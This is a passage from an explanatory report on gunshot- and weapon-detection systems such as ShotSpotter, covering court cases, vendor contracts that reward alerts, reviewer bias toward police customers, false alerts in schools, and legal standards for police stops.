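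That is a good argument against a conspiracy, but context bias doesn't require one. An analyst who wants to help and knows what the police are looking for can mistake a pop for a gunshot without agreeing to anything or noticing any influence.

The claims against the city and two officers went to trial in April 2024, and the jury rejected all of them. Simmons appealed, partly because the jury had heard the ShotSpotter recording. A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* on June 23, 2025. The order doesn't set a precedent that other courts must follow.

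In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, SoundThinking's chief executive, Clark, and its head of litigation support, Dooher, welcomed the order as a clear victory and wrote that the court had rejected claims that the evidence was prejudicial and untrustworthy. But the trial judge had barred the company's employees from giving an expert opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots. Greene could explain how the system made and stored the recordings, and the jurors had to decide for themselves what they heard. The Second Circuit held that this was within the judge's discretion, but it did not find that the first sound was a gunshot. It noted that Simmons's lawyer had been free to question Greene about the helicopter label and the two sounds that the system had initially left out.

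The two verdicts are consistent. In the criminal trial, prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Simmons fired at Ferrigno, while in the civil trial Simmons had to persuade the jury that his own claims were more likely true than not. A person who thought the two stories about equally likely could have voted against the prosecutors in 2017 and against Simmons in 2024.

### Ernesto Godinez and the five missing shots

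In a Chicago case, re-analysis almost certainly identified real gunfire. Early on May 4, 2018, federal agents were replacing tracking devices on gang members' cars when someone opened fire. A bullet went through Special Agent Kevin Crump's neck and face, and another agent fired back twice. Prosecutors charged Ernesto Godinez, a gang member who lived nearby.

According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Godinez*, published by FindLaw, ShotSpotter first detected only the agent's two shots, so it had missed the ones that wounded Crump. About an hour later, Chicago police asked the company to search for more, and it found five that came a few seconds earlier from up the street. Greene testified that such requests come "on a semiregular basis with all of our customers."

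According to the appeals court, the police asked for clips of five shots. If they gave the analyst that number, the analyst knew which result would fit. The quoted part of Greene's testimony mentions only a search for additional audio, so the police may not have given the number.

In this case, though, the police had plenty of evidence besides the recording. Agents had heard five shots, and one saw muzzle flashes near a passage between two houses. Investigators found five shiny casings there, all from the same gun, and a bullet with Crump's DNA. Even the dissenting appeals judge accepted that the shooter had stood at the entrance to that passage. If the analyst did know what the police wanted, that knowledge probably did no harm.

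Godinez argued before trial that ShotSpotter had deliberately placed the shots at the crime scene. In 2021, the appeals court wrote that it had no reason to think anyone had manipulated the analysis. But it also held that the trial judge had been wrong to admit the evidence without examining the method more closely, partly because the jump from two shots to seven raised the question of how the company finds and counts shots. The court considered the mistake harmless given the other evidence and upheld the conviction, for which Godinez had been sentenced to 200 months.

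The dissenting judge objected that nothing placed Godinez at the spot where the gun was fired. Cameras had recorded him about 100 feet from the casings. More reliable gunshot detection wouldn't have settled that dispute, since microphones can at best locate a gun and count its shots.

One correct re-analysis doesn't show that the method is reliable, because an analyst who found extra shots every time the police asked would also have been right about Godinez's street. Testing the method would require cases in which the police asked an analyst to look for shots that nobody had fired.

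### Michael Williams and the firecracker

The Williams case is a poor example of altered evidence, though many people know it as one. On May 31, 2020, Michael Williams, then 65, was giving a ride to a 25-year-old neighbor, Safarian Herring, when Herring was fatally shot. Williams said someone had fired into his car through an open window. The police concluded that Williams had shot Herring inside the car.

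A ShotSpotter reviewer changed the software's label for the sound from firecracker (98% confidence) to gunshot within about a minute, according to a news correction quoted in ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022). IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* points out that the police hadn't received the alert yet. They had no theory about Williams at that point, so they couldn't have steered the reviewer toward one.

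The reviewer may well have been right. Somebody did shoot Herring, and Williams himself placed the gunfire at the intersection where the system located it. If the software's 98% confidence rating was accurate, about one in 50 sounds rated that way would not be a firecracker, and part of a reviewer's job is to catch those. But nobody has shown how often reviewers are right when they overrule a rating that high.

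The more serious problem was how the authorities used the alert. ShotSpotter's contract with Chicago warned that the system usually couldn't be relied on to detect shots inside vehicles or buildings, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. If so, the alert was evidence for Williams's account. Suppose the system detects 80% of shots fired in the street and 10% of those fired inside a car. An alert is then eight times as likely for a shot fired outside the car as for one fired inside. The open window makes this comparison less clear because it would have let out more of the sound.

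In a statement on the case, SoundThinking (2026) says it contacted the prosecutors when it learned they believed the shot came from inside the car, and told them that its system is not designed to detect gunfire in an enclosed vehicle and that the acoustic evidence didn't support their theory. It says it normally gets involved only when prosecutors, public defenders or courts ask, and believes its intervention was responsible for Williams's release. If this account is accurate, the company acted against its customer's interest by correcting the prosecution's case, which counts against the idea that its staff always support the police.

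Williams's public defenders, including Brendan Max, had also filed a motion to exclude the evidence. The ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* reports that prosecutors withdrew it after that motion. The company says the defense had the same recordings but never raised the problem of gunfire inside a car. The company's warning, the defense motion, or both could have led prosecutors to drop the case.

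A judge dismissed the charges in July 2021 at the prosecutors' request, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail. SoundThinking disputes that its alert led to the arrest, which came almost three months later, and says that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter. An Associated Press account quoted in The Washington Times (2022) describes the key evidence as a silent video of a car driving through an intersection and a loud bang that ShotSpotter picked up. The police may have left the alert out of the arrest report even though prosecutors later relied on it.

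Williams sued Chicago in 2022. The MacArthur Justice Center's *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (2022) added claims on behalf of everyone the city's police had stopped or would stop while responding to an alert. SoundThinking was not a defendant. The case ended in March 2026 with a $500,000 payment from the city to Williams. WTTW News reports that Williams accepted the city's formal offer of judgment and that the outcome included no finding that his claims were valid.

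### The mile that the gunshot never moved

Much of the public argument about these cases began with a Vice article published on July 26, 2021, "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI." It covered the Simmons, Godinez and Williams cases. Its most damaging claim, based on the defense motion, was that an analyst had moved the reported location of the gunfire in the Williams case by a mile, to a place where a camera had recorded Williams's car.

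That claim was wrong. The original alert and the later forensic report both put the sound at the same intersection, and the company told IPVM that the two sets of coordinates differed by about 23 meters. The street address changed because the coordinates fell inside a large park. The first alert used the park's official address, about a mile away, while the forensic report gave the street where the sensors had located the shot.

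The Associated Press had also reported a change of location. In March 2022, after ShotSpotter sent it the full alert, the AP clarified that the address had changed but the mapped location had not. ShotSpotter listed five other publications that had corrected or retracted similar claims. Vice initially refused to do so, and its lawyer wrote that the difference between "coordinates" and "address" didn't change the gist of the story. Vice later said in an editor's note, reproduced in SoundThinking's *VICE Media and ShotSpotter Resolve Dispute*, that both reports had identified the same intersection. It also clarified that the jury in the Simmons case heard a redacted copy of the recording after the company had deleted the original.

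The correction removes the strongest apparent example of steering. Moving a sound by a mile to put it next to a suspect's car would have been very hard to explain innocently, but the change only replaced a park's address with that of the nearest street.

ShotSpotter had sued Vice for defamation, asking for about $300 million. A Delaware Superior Court judge dismissed the suit in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022), before Vice added the editor's note. The judge concluded from Greene's testimony that there was "a pattern of alterations" and that police had requested some of them. This supports the article's claims about changed labels and shot counts, but not the tweets in which a Vice editor accused police of asking the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air." The judge treated the tweets as protected opinion and did not find that anyone had fabricated a gunshot.

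In SDM's *ShotSpotter Responds to VICE Article*, the company said that it had never altered a court-admissible forensic report to fit a police narrative, and that Vice had confused preparing these reports with reviewing live alerts. ShotSpotter told IPVM that a forensic analysis is more detailed, so it may reveal several gunshots where the first alert didn't.

This is a reasonable explanation for why counts can rise, but a more careful analysis should sometimes lower them too, for example by showing that a supposed shot was an echo. The company's denial also covers only deliberate changes. An analyst influenced by context would believe that the extra sound was a gunshot, and would deny changing anything to fit the police account.

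### "All the time" or "a tiny number of cases"

Greene's testimony suggests that customers often influence the record. At the Simmons trial, he said that changing a classification on a customer's instruction "happens all the time," according to the Delaware court. He added that the company had refused some requests but typically trusts its police customers "to be really upfront and honest with us." An honest officer can still be wrong about who fired first, so that trust doesn't prevent errors.

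By contrast, ShotSpotter executive Sam Klepper said that customers ask the company to check a location in "a tiny number of cases," the ABA Journal reports. The two men were talking about different kinds of request, and their descriptions could both be fair. Vice reported that Chicago got about 21,000 alerts a year. If police there asked for a second look at one in 1,000, that would be a tiny share but still almost two requests a month.

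Many of these changes are probably harmless or useful. If officers find casings after the system labeled a sound a firecracker, telling the company makes its records more accurate. But the new label can't serve as independent support for the casings, because it depends on them. A prosecutor who presents both to a jury without explaining this is counting the same evidence twice.

No finding in the three cases has been proven false. The re-analysis for Godinez was almost certainly right, the reviewer in the Williams case acted before the police had a theory, and the fifth sound in the Simmons case is still in dispute. But the court records do establish that police can ask for a particular kind of result, that the company's staff may know which result the police want, and that a prosecution can depend on what the staff find.

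We can't estimate from these three cases how often re-analysis goes wrong. They became public because defendants, lawyers and journalists fought over them. The company said in 2021 that courts had admitted its evidence or testimony in more than 190 cases, but dividing three by that number would be meaningless, since many of those cases may have involved no re-analysis and few got this much scrutiny.

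A better estimate would need a record of every request, including those where analysts found no extra shots, and of how many times they listened, which the final reports might not show. Suppose police ask for extra shots in 100 cases and the analysts find them in 60. With the error rates used earlier and one listen per case, about three of those 60 findings would be false. If the analysts listened up to three times and stopped at the first positive result, about 15 would be false.

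## Why a vendor's reviewers may lean toward the customer

In the Simmons case, ShotSpotter's staff looked for another shot because a police officer asked about one. But the company depends on police departments for its income, which could influence its reviewers even when no officer makes a request. Reviewers can learn which mistakes police complain about. A reviewer who worries about complaints may start approving doubtful sounds they would once have dismissed, perhaps without noticing the change.

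Customers differ on how many alerts they want. A police chief facing questions about a missed shooting wants more, while one whose officers keep responding to firecrackers wants fewer. So it matters which mistakes cost the vendor money, as some do under its contracts.

### New York's 90% target

When the New York Police Department (NYPD) renewed its contract in 2021, it set the company a target of detecting 90% of outdoor gunfire, apart from silenced and very small-caliber guns, and locating it to within 25 meters. The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, published a review of the contract in 2024 that gives the formula for the monthly score:

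alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed incidents + false negatives).

Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings that the system didn't detect, and false negatives are shootings that it detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. The formula has no term for false alerts. An alert about a firecracker improves the score because it counts as an alert sent.

In September 2022, Manhattan's score was 146 / (146 + 14 + 5), or 88.5%. Another 25 alerts would have raised it to 90%, even if all 25 had been for firecrackers. SoundThinking owes the city two weeks of a borough's fees if that borough falls short in at least two months of a quarter. Manhattan had already fallen short in July, so falling short again in September cost the company $23,173.

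In terms of the threshold rule, this contract makes the cost of a false alert zero or slightly negative. A reviewer who cared only about the score would send an alert for every sound, but SoundThinking's reviewers dismiss most of what they hear. The company also paid the penalty for that quarter, though about six more alerts a week in September would have avoided it.

In the 2025 press release *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller's office says the audit found that the contract gives SoundThinking a significant incentive to over-report. That is a fair description of the formula. SoundThinking responded that the contract includes financial penalties and that the company welcomes the accountability. But it pays those penalties for missing or dismissing shootings, so they add to the incentive to send more alerts.

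They are also small. SoundThinking says it paid $90,756 from January 2022 through June 2024, about 0.5% of its New York fees for that period. The most it could owe is $1,128,418 a year, about 15% of a year's fees.

### How many alerts New York's police confirmed

The auditors also checked what officers found when they responded to alerts in eight months of 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed between 8% and 20% of the alerts as shootings. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, or 13%. They couldn't confirm 771 and recorded the other 47 as unfounded, meaning the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they didn't confirm.

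As in Chicago, an unconfirmed alert may still have been a real shooting, so the 47 unfounded alerts are more informative. They make up 5% of the month's total, ten times the 0.5% false-positive rate the company reports across all customers. One month in one city can't disprove a national average, but the higher rate fits the suspicion that police often recognize a false alert without reporting it to the company.

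The NYPD objected that the confirmed share covers only what officers find at the scene, and that later investigation may confirm more shootings. The auditors pointed out that the department doesn't record those later confirmations. The NYPD also said that officers already on patrol respond to the alerts, so nobody has to work overtime. SoundThinking called the audit "gravely flawed" and said it measured the wrong thing, because what matters is whether police learn about gunfire quickly enough to save lives.

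These replies help explain why the contract has no penalty for false alerts. In June 2023, officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each unfounded alert. A department that thinks its patrols can spare this time has little reason to pay for fewer such alerts. A resident whom officers stop because of a false alert might see more harm in it than the department does, but residents don't negotiate the contract.

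### Sacramento's contract

The City of Sacramento's 2025 contract has a similar 90% target, and its formula doesn't penalize false alerts either. It counts a missed or badly located shooting only if the city has physical or other credible evidence of gunfire. It doesn't require such evidence for the company's successes. Strictly speaking, an alert for a firecracker shouldn't count as a success, but the contract doesn't require anyone to check whether the sound was gunfire.

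Sacramento's formula may put less pressure on individual reviewers than New York's. It counts an incident as missed only if the system reported no location at all. New York's formula explicitly counts a shot that the microphones located but a reviewer mistakenly dismissed, while on a literal reading Sacramento's wouldn't, because the system did produce a location.

The penalty is also smaller. SoundThinking promises to meet standards for detection, review speed and uptime, but it owes the city a free week only for a quarter in which it fails at least two of them. If it misses too many shootings but reviews sounds quickly and keeps the system running, it owes nothing. The free week is worth about $10,200, which the city gets as a discount at a future renewal.

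Under the contract, reviewers also send an alert when they are unsure whether a sound is gunfire, but they mark it "Probable Gunfire" instead of sending the gunfire alert they use when they are confident. They send no alert only if they think the sound is unlikely to be gunfire. The company and the city have therefore agreed on a threshold well below certainty. That is a legitimate choice for a city, and officers can see from the label that the reviewer was uncertain.

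Older terms favored sending alerts even more. Under the 2015 *ShotSpotter Flex Services Agreement* from SST, as the company was then called, if the review center couldn't process a sound within about a minute, the system sent the incident to the customer unreviewed, with the software's classification. That default makes sense only if both sides worried more about a late or missing alert than about a false one.

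The contracts also cover evidence for trials. SST's *ShotSpotter Services Agreement* offers forensic reports for investigations and for the customer's "prosecutorial requirements," and expert witnesses for the same purpose. Sacramento pays $350 an hour for an expert whether or not the case ends in a conviction, which is a real safeguard.

But the customer who orders the report is nearly always on the prosecution's side. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking wrote that it had prepared 586 detailed forensic reports for New York cases at the request of the police or prosecutors. It added, as a point in its favor, that prosecutors had credited one of its experts as integral to successful prosecutions. An honest analyst could earn that praise, but a company would also want to keep receiving it.

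### "Adopting a New York State of Mind"

Customers can influence reviewers through ordinary requests as well as contracts. In 2021, David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the review centers, wrote the confidential operations document that the Associated Press obtained. In a section titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind," he said that the NYPD had asked the company not to send alerts marked as probable gunfire. The department wanted reviewers to decide whether or not a sound was gunfire.

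According to the document, this trains the reviewer to be "decisive and accurate" and "attempts to remove a doubtful publication." Experts who spoke to the AP worried that it would instead encourage reviewers under time pressure to classify doubtful sounds as gunshots.

Reviewers could dismiss doubtful sounds or upgrade them to definite alerts. Suppose they would normally send 70 definite alerts and 30 probable ones. If they dismiss the 30 doubtful sounds, the police get 70 alerts and probably miss some shootings. If they upgrade all 30, the police get the same 100 alerts but no longer know which ones are doubtful. The document seems to favor dismissing doubtful sounds, while New York's formula rewards upgrading them. The company could show which happened by comparing how often it sent alerts for doubtful sounds before and after the change, but it hasn't published those figures.

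A police department might have good reasons for this request. Dispatchers have to decide whether to send a car, and the label "probable" doesn't help them much if they always send one. But removing the label doesn't make the recording any clearer, and officers who later rely on the alert may take it for a confident judgment.

### A clarinet in Florida

ZeroEyes, whose software looks for guns in security camera footage, also has its own employees check alerts before sending them out. In December 2025, it alerted police to a man in camouflage at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, with a suspected weapon "being held in the position of a shouldered rifle." AI Incident Database's *ZeroEyes AI Surveillance System Reportedly Flagged Clarinet as Gun* dates the incident to December 9. The school went into lockdown while an officer searched the classrooms. According to The Washington Post's *A school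 locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), the officer eventually found a student with a clarinet, wearing a military costume for a Christmas-themed dress-up day.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that neither the company nor the school thought the alert was an error. The school district declined to comment, though the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. Alaimo said that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt." It is unusual for a vendor to describe its threshold so directly in terms of what its customers want. TechSpot reports that the district pays $250,000 for its subscription.

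A very low threshold can be reasonable in a school. Passing an image with a 1% chance of showing a real gun makes sense if missing a gunman is at least 99 times as bad as a false alert, and many parents would agree that it is. But the police then need to know that the image probably doesn't show a gun. The alert in Oviedo did say "suspected," but its detailed description of how the student held the object could easily make the suspicion sound stronger.

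Customer pressure may have played no part in this decision. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a reviewer who sees a computer alert for a gun and knows that seconds may matter will err on the side of calling it a weapon. Automation bias and time pressure could have produced the same alert even if the school had paid nothing for the service.

### Reviewers and customer complaints

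Max is worried that the job advertisements for reviewers ask for customer service skills, but there may be a mundane reason. Sacramento's contract makes the Incident Review Center responsible for first-line customer support, day and night. Police contact the center to report a missed or misclassified incident, ask for audio or get help logging in.

This arrangement also sends complaints to the center where reviewers work. Since missed shootings are easier to notice than false alerts, the center will receive complaints about a larger share of them. Reviewers who learn from these complaints would probably come to worry more about missing shots than about sending false alerts, even if no manager mentions revenue. The contract doesn't specify whether the same employees review sounds and take complaints, so some reviewers may hear few of them.

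Both companies like to hire people with police or military experience. They know guns, and they may also share the customer's view of which mistakes are worse. Neither company has published a comparison of how these recruits and other reviewers judge the same alerts.

### When one customer matters a lot

In early 2021, the City of Chicago accounted for 13% of ShotSpotter's revenue. A company can survive losing a customer that large, but its managers will listen carefully when that customer complains.

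New York's police department is also a valuable customer for the company. SoundThinking (2025) valued the department's three-year ShotSpotter renewal at about $21.8 million. The next month, SoundThinking (2025) announced that a subsidiary would keep supplying the department with case-management software and related services for about $43 million over three years. If the department became unhappy, the company could therefore lose much more than the ShotSpotter contract.

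The city renewed the contract despite the critical audit. On February 5, 2025, Lander refused to register the contract because its paperwork broke the city's procurement rules, and he said the audit played no part in his decision. The company, which had called the paperwork problem a technicality, announced the renewal on February 18.

None of this money goes directly to a reviewer for passing a particular sound. Revenue can affect reviewers' decisions only through an indirect connection, such as a manager's instructions, training, or fear of losing their job. Research on expert witnesses suggests that even a weak connection can matter.

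### Experts who knew which side had hired them

In 2013, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues published an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They paid the experts to read the same files on several sex offenders and score each offender on two standard risk scales. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The effect was stronger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgment.

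This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the experts had the same files and differed only in who they thought had hired them. In real trials, lawyers can also choose experts who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether being hired changed anyone's opinion. But the study had no group working for a neutral party, so we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's scored too low, or both.

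The result applies better to SoundThinking's forensic staff than to its reviewers. An analyst preparing a report for a prosecutor knows which side asked for it and has time to think about the case. A reviewer judging a two-second clip usually doesn't know of any suspect, so can't favor one side's account of who fired. The reviewer could still favor sending an alert, but the experiment didn't test that.

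### A length-of-stay target and a witness statement

Examples from two other industries show how companies can put pressure on individual employees. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that used software to predict how long patients would need nursing home care after leaving the hospital. According to internal documents and former employees, the company told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. Case managers who missed these targets risked being disciplined or fired.

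A case manager with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, has a predicted total of 340 days. If the 1% target applies to that total, the margin is 3.4 days. Letting one patient stay an extra week would use about twice that margin, unless others left early. The case manager can still overrule the software for any one patient, but not for many. UnitedHealth replied that the software only guides care and doesn't decide coverage.

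In this case the pressure came from the employer, not an outside customer, through a numerical target that managers could enforce. SoundThinking is not known to have set a comparable target for sending alerts.

In the British Post Office scandal, a vendor's staff provided evidence for prosecutions by a powerful customer. The vendor, Fujitsu, supplied Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the people who ran the branches, many of whom said the software was wrong.

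In 2006, the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins drafted a witness statement for the case against Noel Thomas, who ran a Post Office branch on Anglesey. The draft described system failures as "normal occurrences." Documents from the later public inquiry show that a Post Office investigator objected to this phrase as "a really poor choice of words," because it might support Thomas's claim that the system was to blame. The inquiry also heard that the prosecution had suggested changes to the engineer's evidence against Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted in 2010. The Court of Appeal overturned both convictions in 2021.

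The Post Office investigator's comment is much more explicit than anything in the ShotSpotter records. The investigator objected to a statement because it might help the defendant, whereas the officer in the Simmons case asked whether there were more shots, which he could honestly have wanted to know. The Horizon case shows that customers sometimes make such requests of a vendor's witness, but it doesn't show how often SoundThinking's customers do.

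A government employer wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure. Max notes that governments run 199 of the 212 accredited forensic laboratories in the United States, and that none is publicly traded. But many of these laboratories belong to police agencies or work mainly for prosecutors. In 2010, an outside review of North Carolina's state crime laboratory found that it had omitted or misstated blood-test results in about 230 cases. The state also charges convicted defendants a laboratory fee, which gives a public laboratory a financial interest in convictions, an incentive that Sacramento's contract avoids.

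### What pushes the other way

A vendor can lose customers over false alerts. Max cites a news report that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, dropped ShotSpotter in 2011 because the system reported firecrackers and backfiring cars as gunfire. The company added its own reviewers that same year, and it seems to have done so partly because customers wanted fewer false alerts.

Vendors can still lose contracts. In June 2026, Detroit's council renewed its ShotSpotter contract by five votes to four, despite concerns about privacy and the $2.1 million cost, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Losing that vote would have cost the company about 23 times as much as all the New York penalties from 2022 to mid-2024. A company that thinks ahead should worry more about giving opponents a list of false alerts than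 about a two-week refund.

But a lost contract is a slow and ambiguous signal. Chicago let its ShotSpotter contract end in 2024, but its council still wanted gunshot detection. In November 2026, it gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to choose a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract ran out, but the system was still running in August 2026 while the city and the company held new talks (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*). Most customers stay. SoundThinking told New York's comptroller that 136 cities had renewed between the start of 2023 and mid-2024.

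Customers do want fewer false alerts when false alerts become too numerous. Sacramento's contract suspends the performance targets around New Year's Eve and Independence Day. During those periods, the software doesn't send sounds it classifies as fireworks to the reviewers or the police. The city accepts a higher risk of missing a shooting to avoid a large number of false alerts.

Cross-examination gives forensic staff a reason to be careful, since a defense lawyer can ask how they found an extra shot and what the police had told them beforehand. But reviewers can reasonably expect never to be questioned in court about a particular sound, because they send hundreds of thousands of alerts a year and the company's employees have testified in a few hundred cases.

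Concern for the company's reputation could discourage both missed shootings and false alerts. But a missed shooting in which someone dies may lead the local news the next day, while false alerts get attention mostly when an auditor counts them or when one has a memorable result, such as police searching a school because a clarinet was mistaken for a weapon.

### Did New York's reviewers change?

Contracts and company statements document the incentives. It is harder to show that they changed reviewers' decisions, but New York's figures allow a rough check by comparing the periods before and after the company's penalties took effect in the second quarter of 2022.

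If reviewers lowered their threshold and passed more doubtful sounds, scores would rise and police would confirm a smaller share of alerts. Consistent with this, scores exceeded 90% in every borough in the first half of 2023, and police confirmed between 8% and 13% of alerts, down from 20% in July 2022 and 17% in September 2022. But the earlier figures come from two summer months, when more people are outside to witness a shooting. Shootings may also have become less common, which would reduce the confirmed share even if reviewers changed nothing.

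Manhattan's monthly figures are more specific, because they separate shots that the microphones missed from those that someone or something dismissed.

| Manhattan, 2022 (monthly average) | January to March | April to December |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 105 | 134 |
| Shootings not detected | 18 | 11 |
| Shootings detected but dismissed | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The number of real shootings that reviewers dismissed rose roughly in line with the number of alerts. If the penalties had made reviewers more willing to pass doubtful sounds, they should have dismissed fewer. The improvement came from detecting shootings that the system would previously have missed, which fits SoundThinking's statement that it moved and replaced sensors in Harlem.

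This is only weak evidence that the reviewers didn't change. The numbers are small, the dismissed shootings include some that the software rejected on its own, and the comparison is between three winter months and the rest of the year. Reviewers may also have adjusted to New York's wishes long before the penalties began.

An experiment like Murrie's would give a clearer answer. SoundThinking could give its reviewers the same ambiguous clips, tell some that the city had complained about missed shootings and others that it had complained about false alerts, and compare how many clips each group passed. Comparing both groups with a third that was told nothing about the city would show which complaint had affected the reviewers' decisions.

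## What police, courts and the law do with a reviewed alert

Even a reviewer with good evidence, enough time and no reason to please a customer may fail to prevent a police response. On October 20, 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a possible gun in the hand of Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting for a ride home after football practice. Allen was holding a bag of Doritos. School safety staff saw the mistake and canceled the alert within two minutes, but police came anyway, drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him.

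Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

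The system came from Omnilert, a Virginia company. Its own staff check alerts before schools get them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, so a vendor's reviewer had already passed this one. The district's staff correctly cancelled the alert, but it had gone out before they reviewed it. Fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to the Baltimore Banner's account of a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text.

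When a SoundThinking reviewer dismisses a sound, the police receive no alert. In Baltimore County, the alert had already gone to 15 people, so a cancellation was a second message that each of them had to see. If each recipient had a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, about 15 of every 1,000 canceled alerts would still bring officers to a school. The real risk is probably lower, since the district has had thousands of alerts since 2023 and few known incidents like this one, but it rises with each added recipient.

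The police could have been another check. In WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several officers look at the picture and conclude that it looks more like a bag than a weapon, but they had already handcuffed and searched Allen.

### What the lawsuit alleges

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on November 17, 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, alleges in *Omnilert*, its page on the case, that the company's reviewers missed the error, that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that officials had "no standards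 or protocols to protect against false Alerts." No court has ruled on these allegations.

The claim about protocols looks overstated, because the district had a protocol that leaves the decision to call the police to its safety office. The principal didn't follow it. A better question is whether a protocol is adequate if it can fail because someone overlooks one text message.

The suit also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Matthews compares this with the inspector general's more specific figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four needed police. Some of the others were replica guns or objects worth a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes, but such an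 alert almost never means a real gun.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. That reasoning is incomplete, since software can ignore race and still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Comparing false alerts per student across groups would be a better test. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police on white students, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

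### What officers may do with someone else's check

American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which is more than a hunch but less than they need for an arrest. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that officers can stop someone because of another department's bulletin if that department had reasonable suspicion when it issued the bulletin, even if the officers don't know the reasons. This lets police act quickly, but the officers making the stop may never see the evidence, even though they are the last people who could check it.

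On that logic, a canceled alert is a poor basis for a stop, even if the officers believed the report. But the courts don't always penalize the police for missing a cancellation. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months earlier but that still appeared in the computer record. They found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use this evidence, because the mistake was isolated carelessness.

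In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a traffic stop in Peoria, Illinois. An officer responding to a ShotSpotter gunshot alert had pulled over the only car leaving the area. The court compared the alert to an anonymous tip and also relied on 911 calls, the early hour and the car's location. Relying on other evidence seems sensible, because the 911 calls didn't depend on ShotSpotter's microphones.

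Max quotes Chicago's inspector general as finding that at least some police officers used ShotSpotter results "in the aggregate" as an extra reason to stop someone or pat them down. If a faulty sensor on one block keeps reporting a nail gun as gunfire, the police become more suspicious of people who walk there, even on days without an alert.

### When software chooses who stands in the line-up

In face recognition, several people can check a result without adding much evidence. The software compares a face in a picture with a database of photos and lists the most similar ones. If the culprit isn't in the database, the list contains only innocent people who look like the culprit.

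Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, the only evidence was a supposed match between grainy security footage and one of Williams's old driver's license photos. The state police, who ran the search, had warned in their report that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit's investigators then put the license photo into a line-up of six. The woman who picked Williams worked for a security contractor and hadn't seen the theft, only the footage. She, the software and the police had therefore all relied on the same blurry video, and Williams resembled the man in it.

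Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, which represented Williams, said the police had "used a computer to create a rigged lineup." An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because of a tip about his car, he looks no more like the thief than the other people in the line-up, and the witness picks him 10% of the time. If software chose him from millions of photos because his face resembled the thief's, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, being picked raises the probability of guilt to 88% in the first case but only 58% in the second, though the witness may sound equally confident in both.

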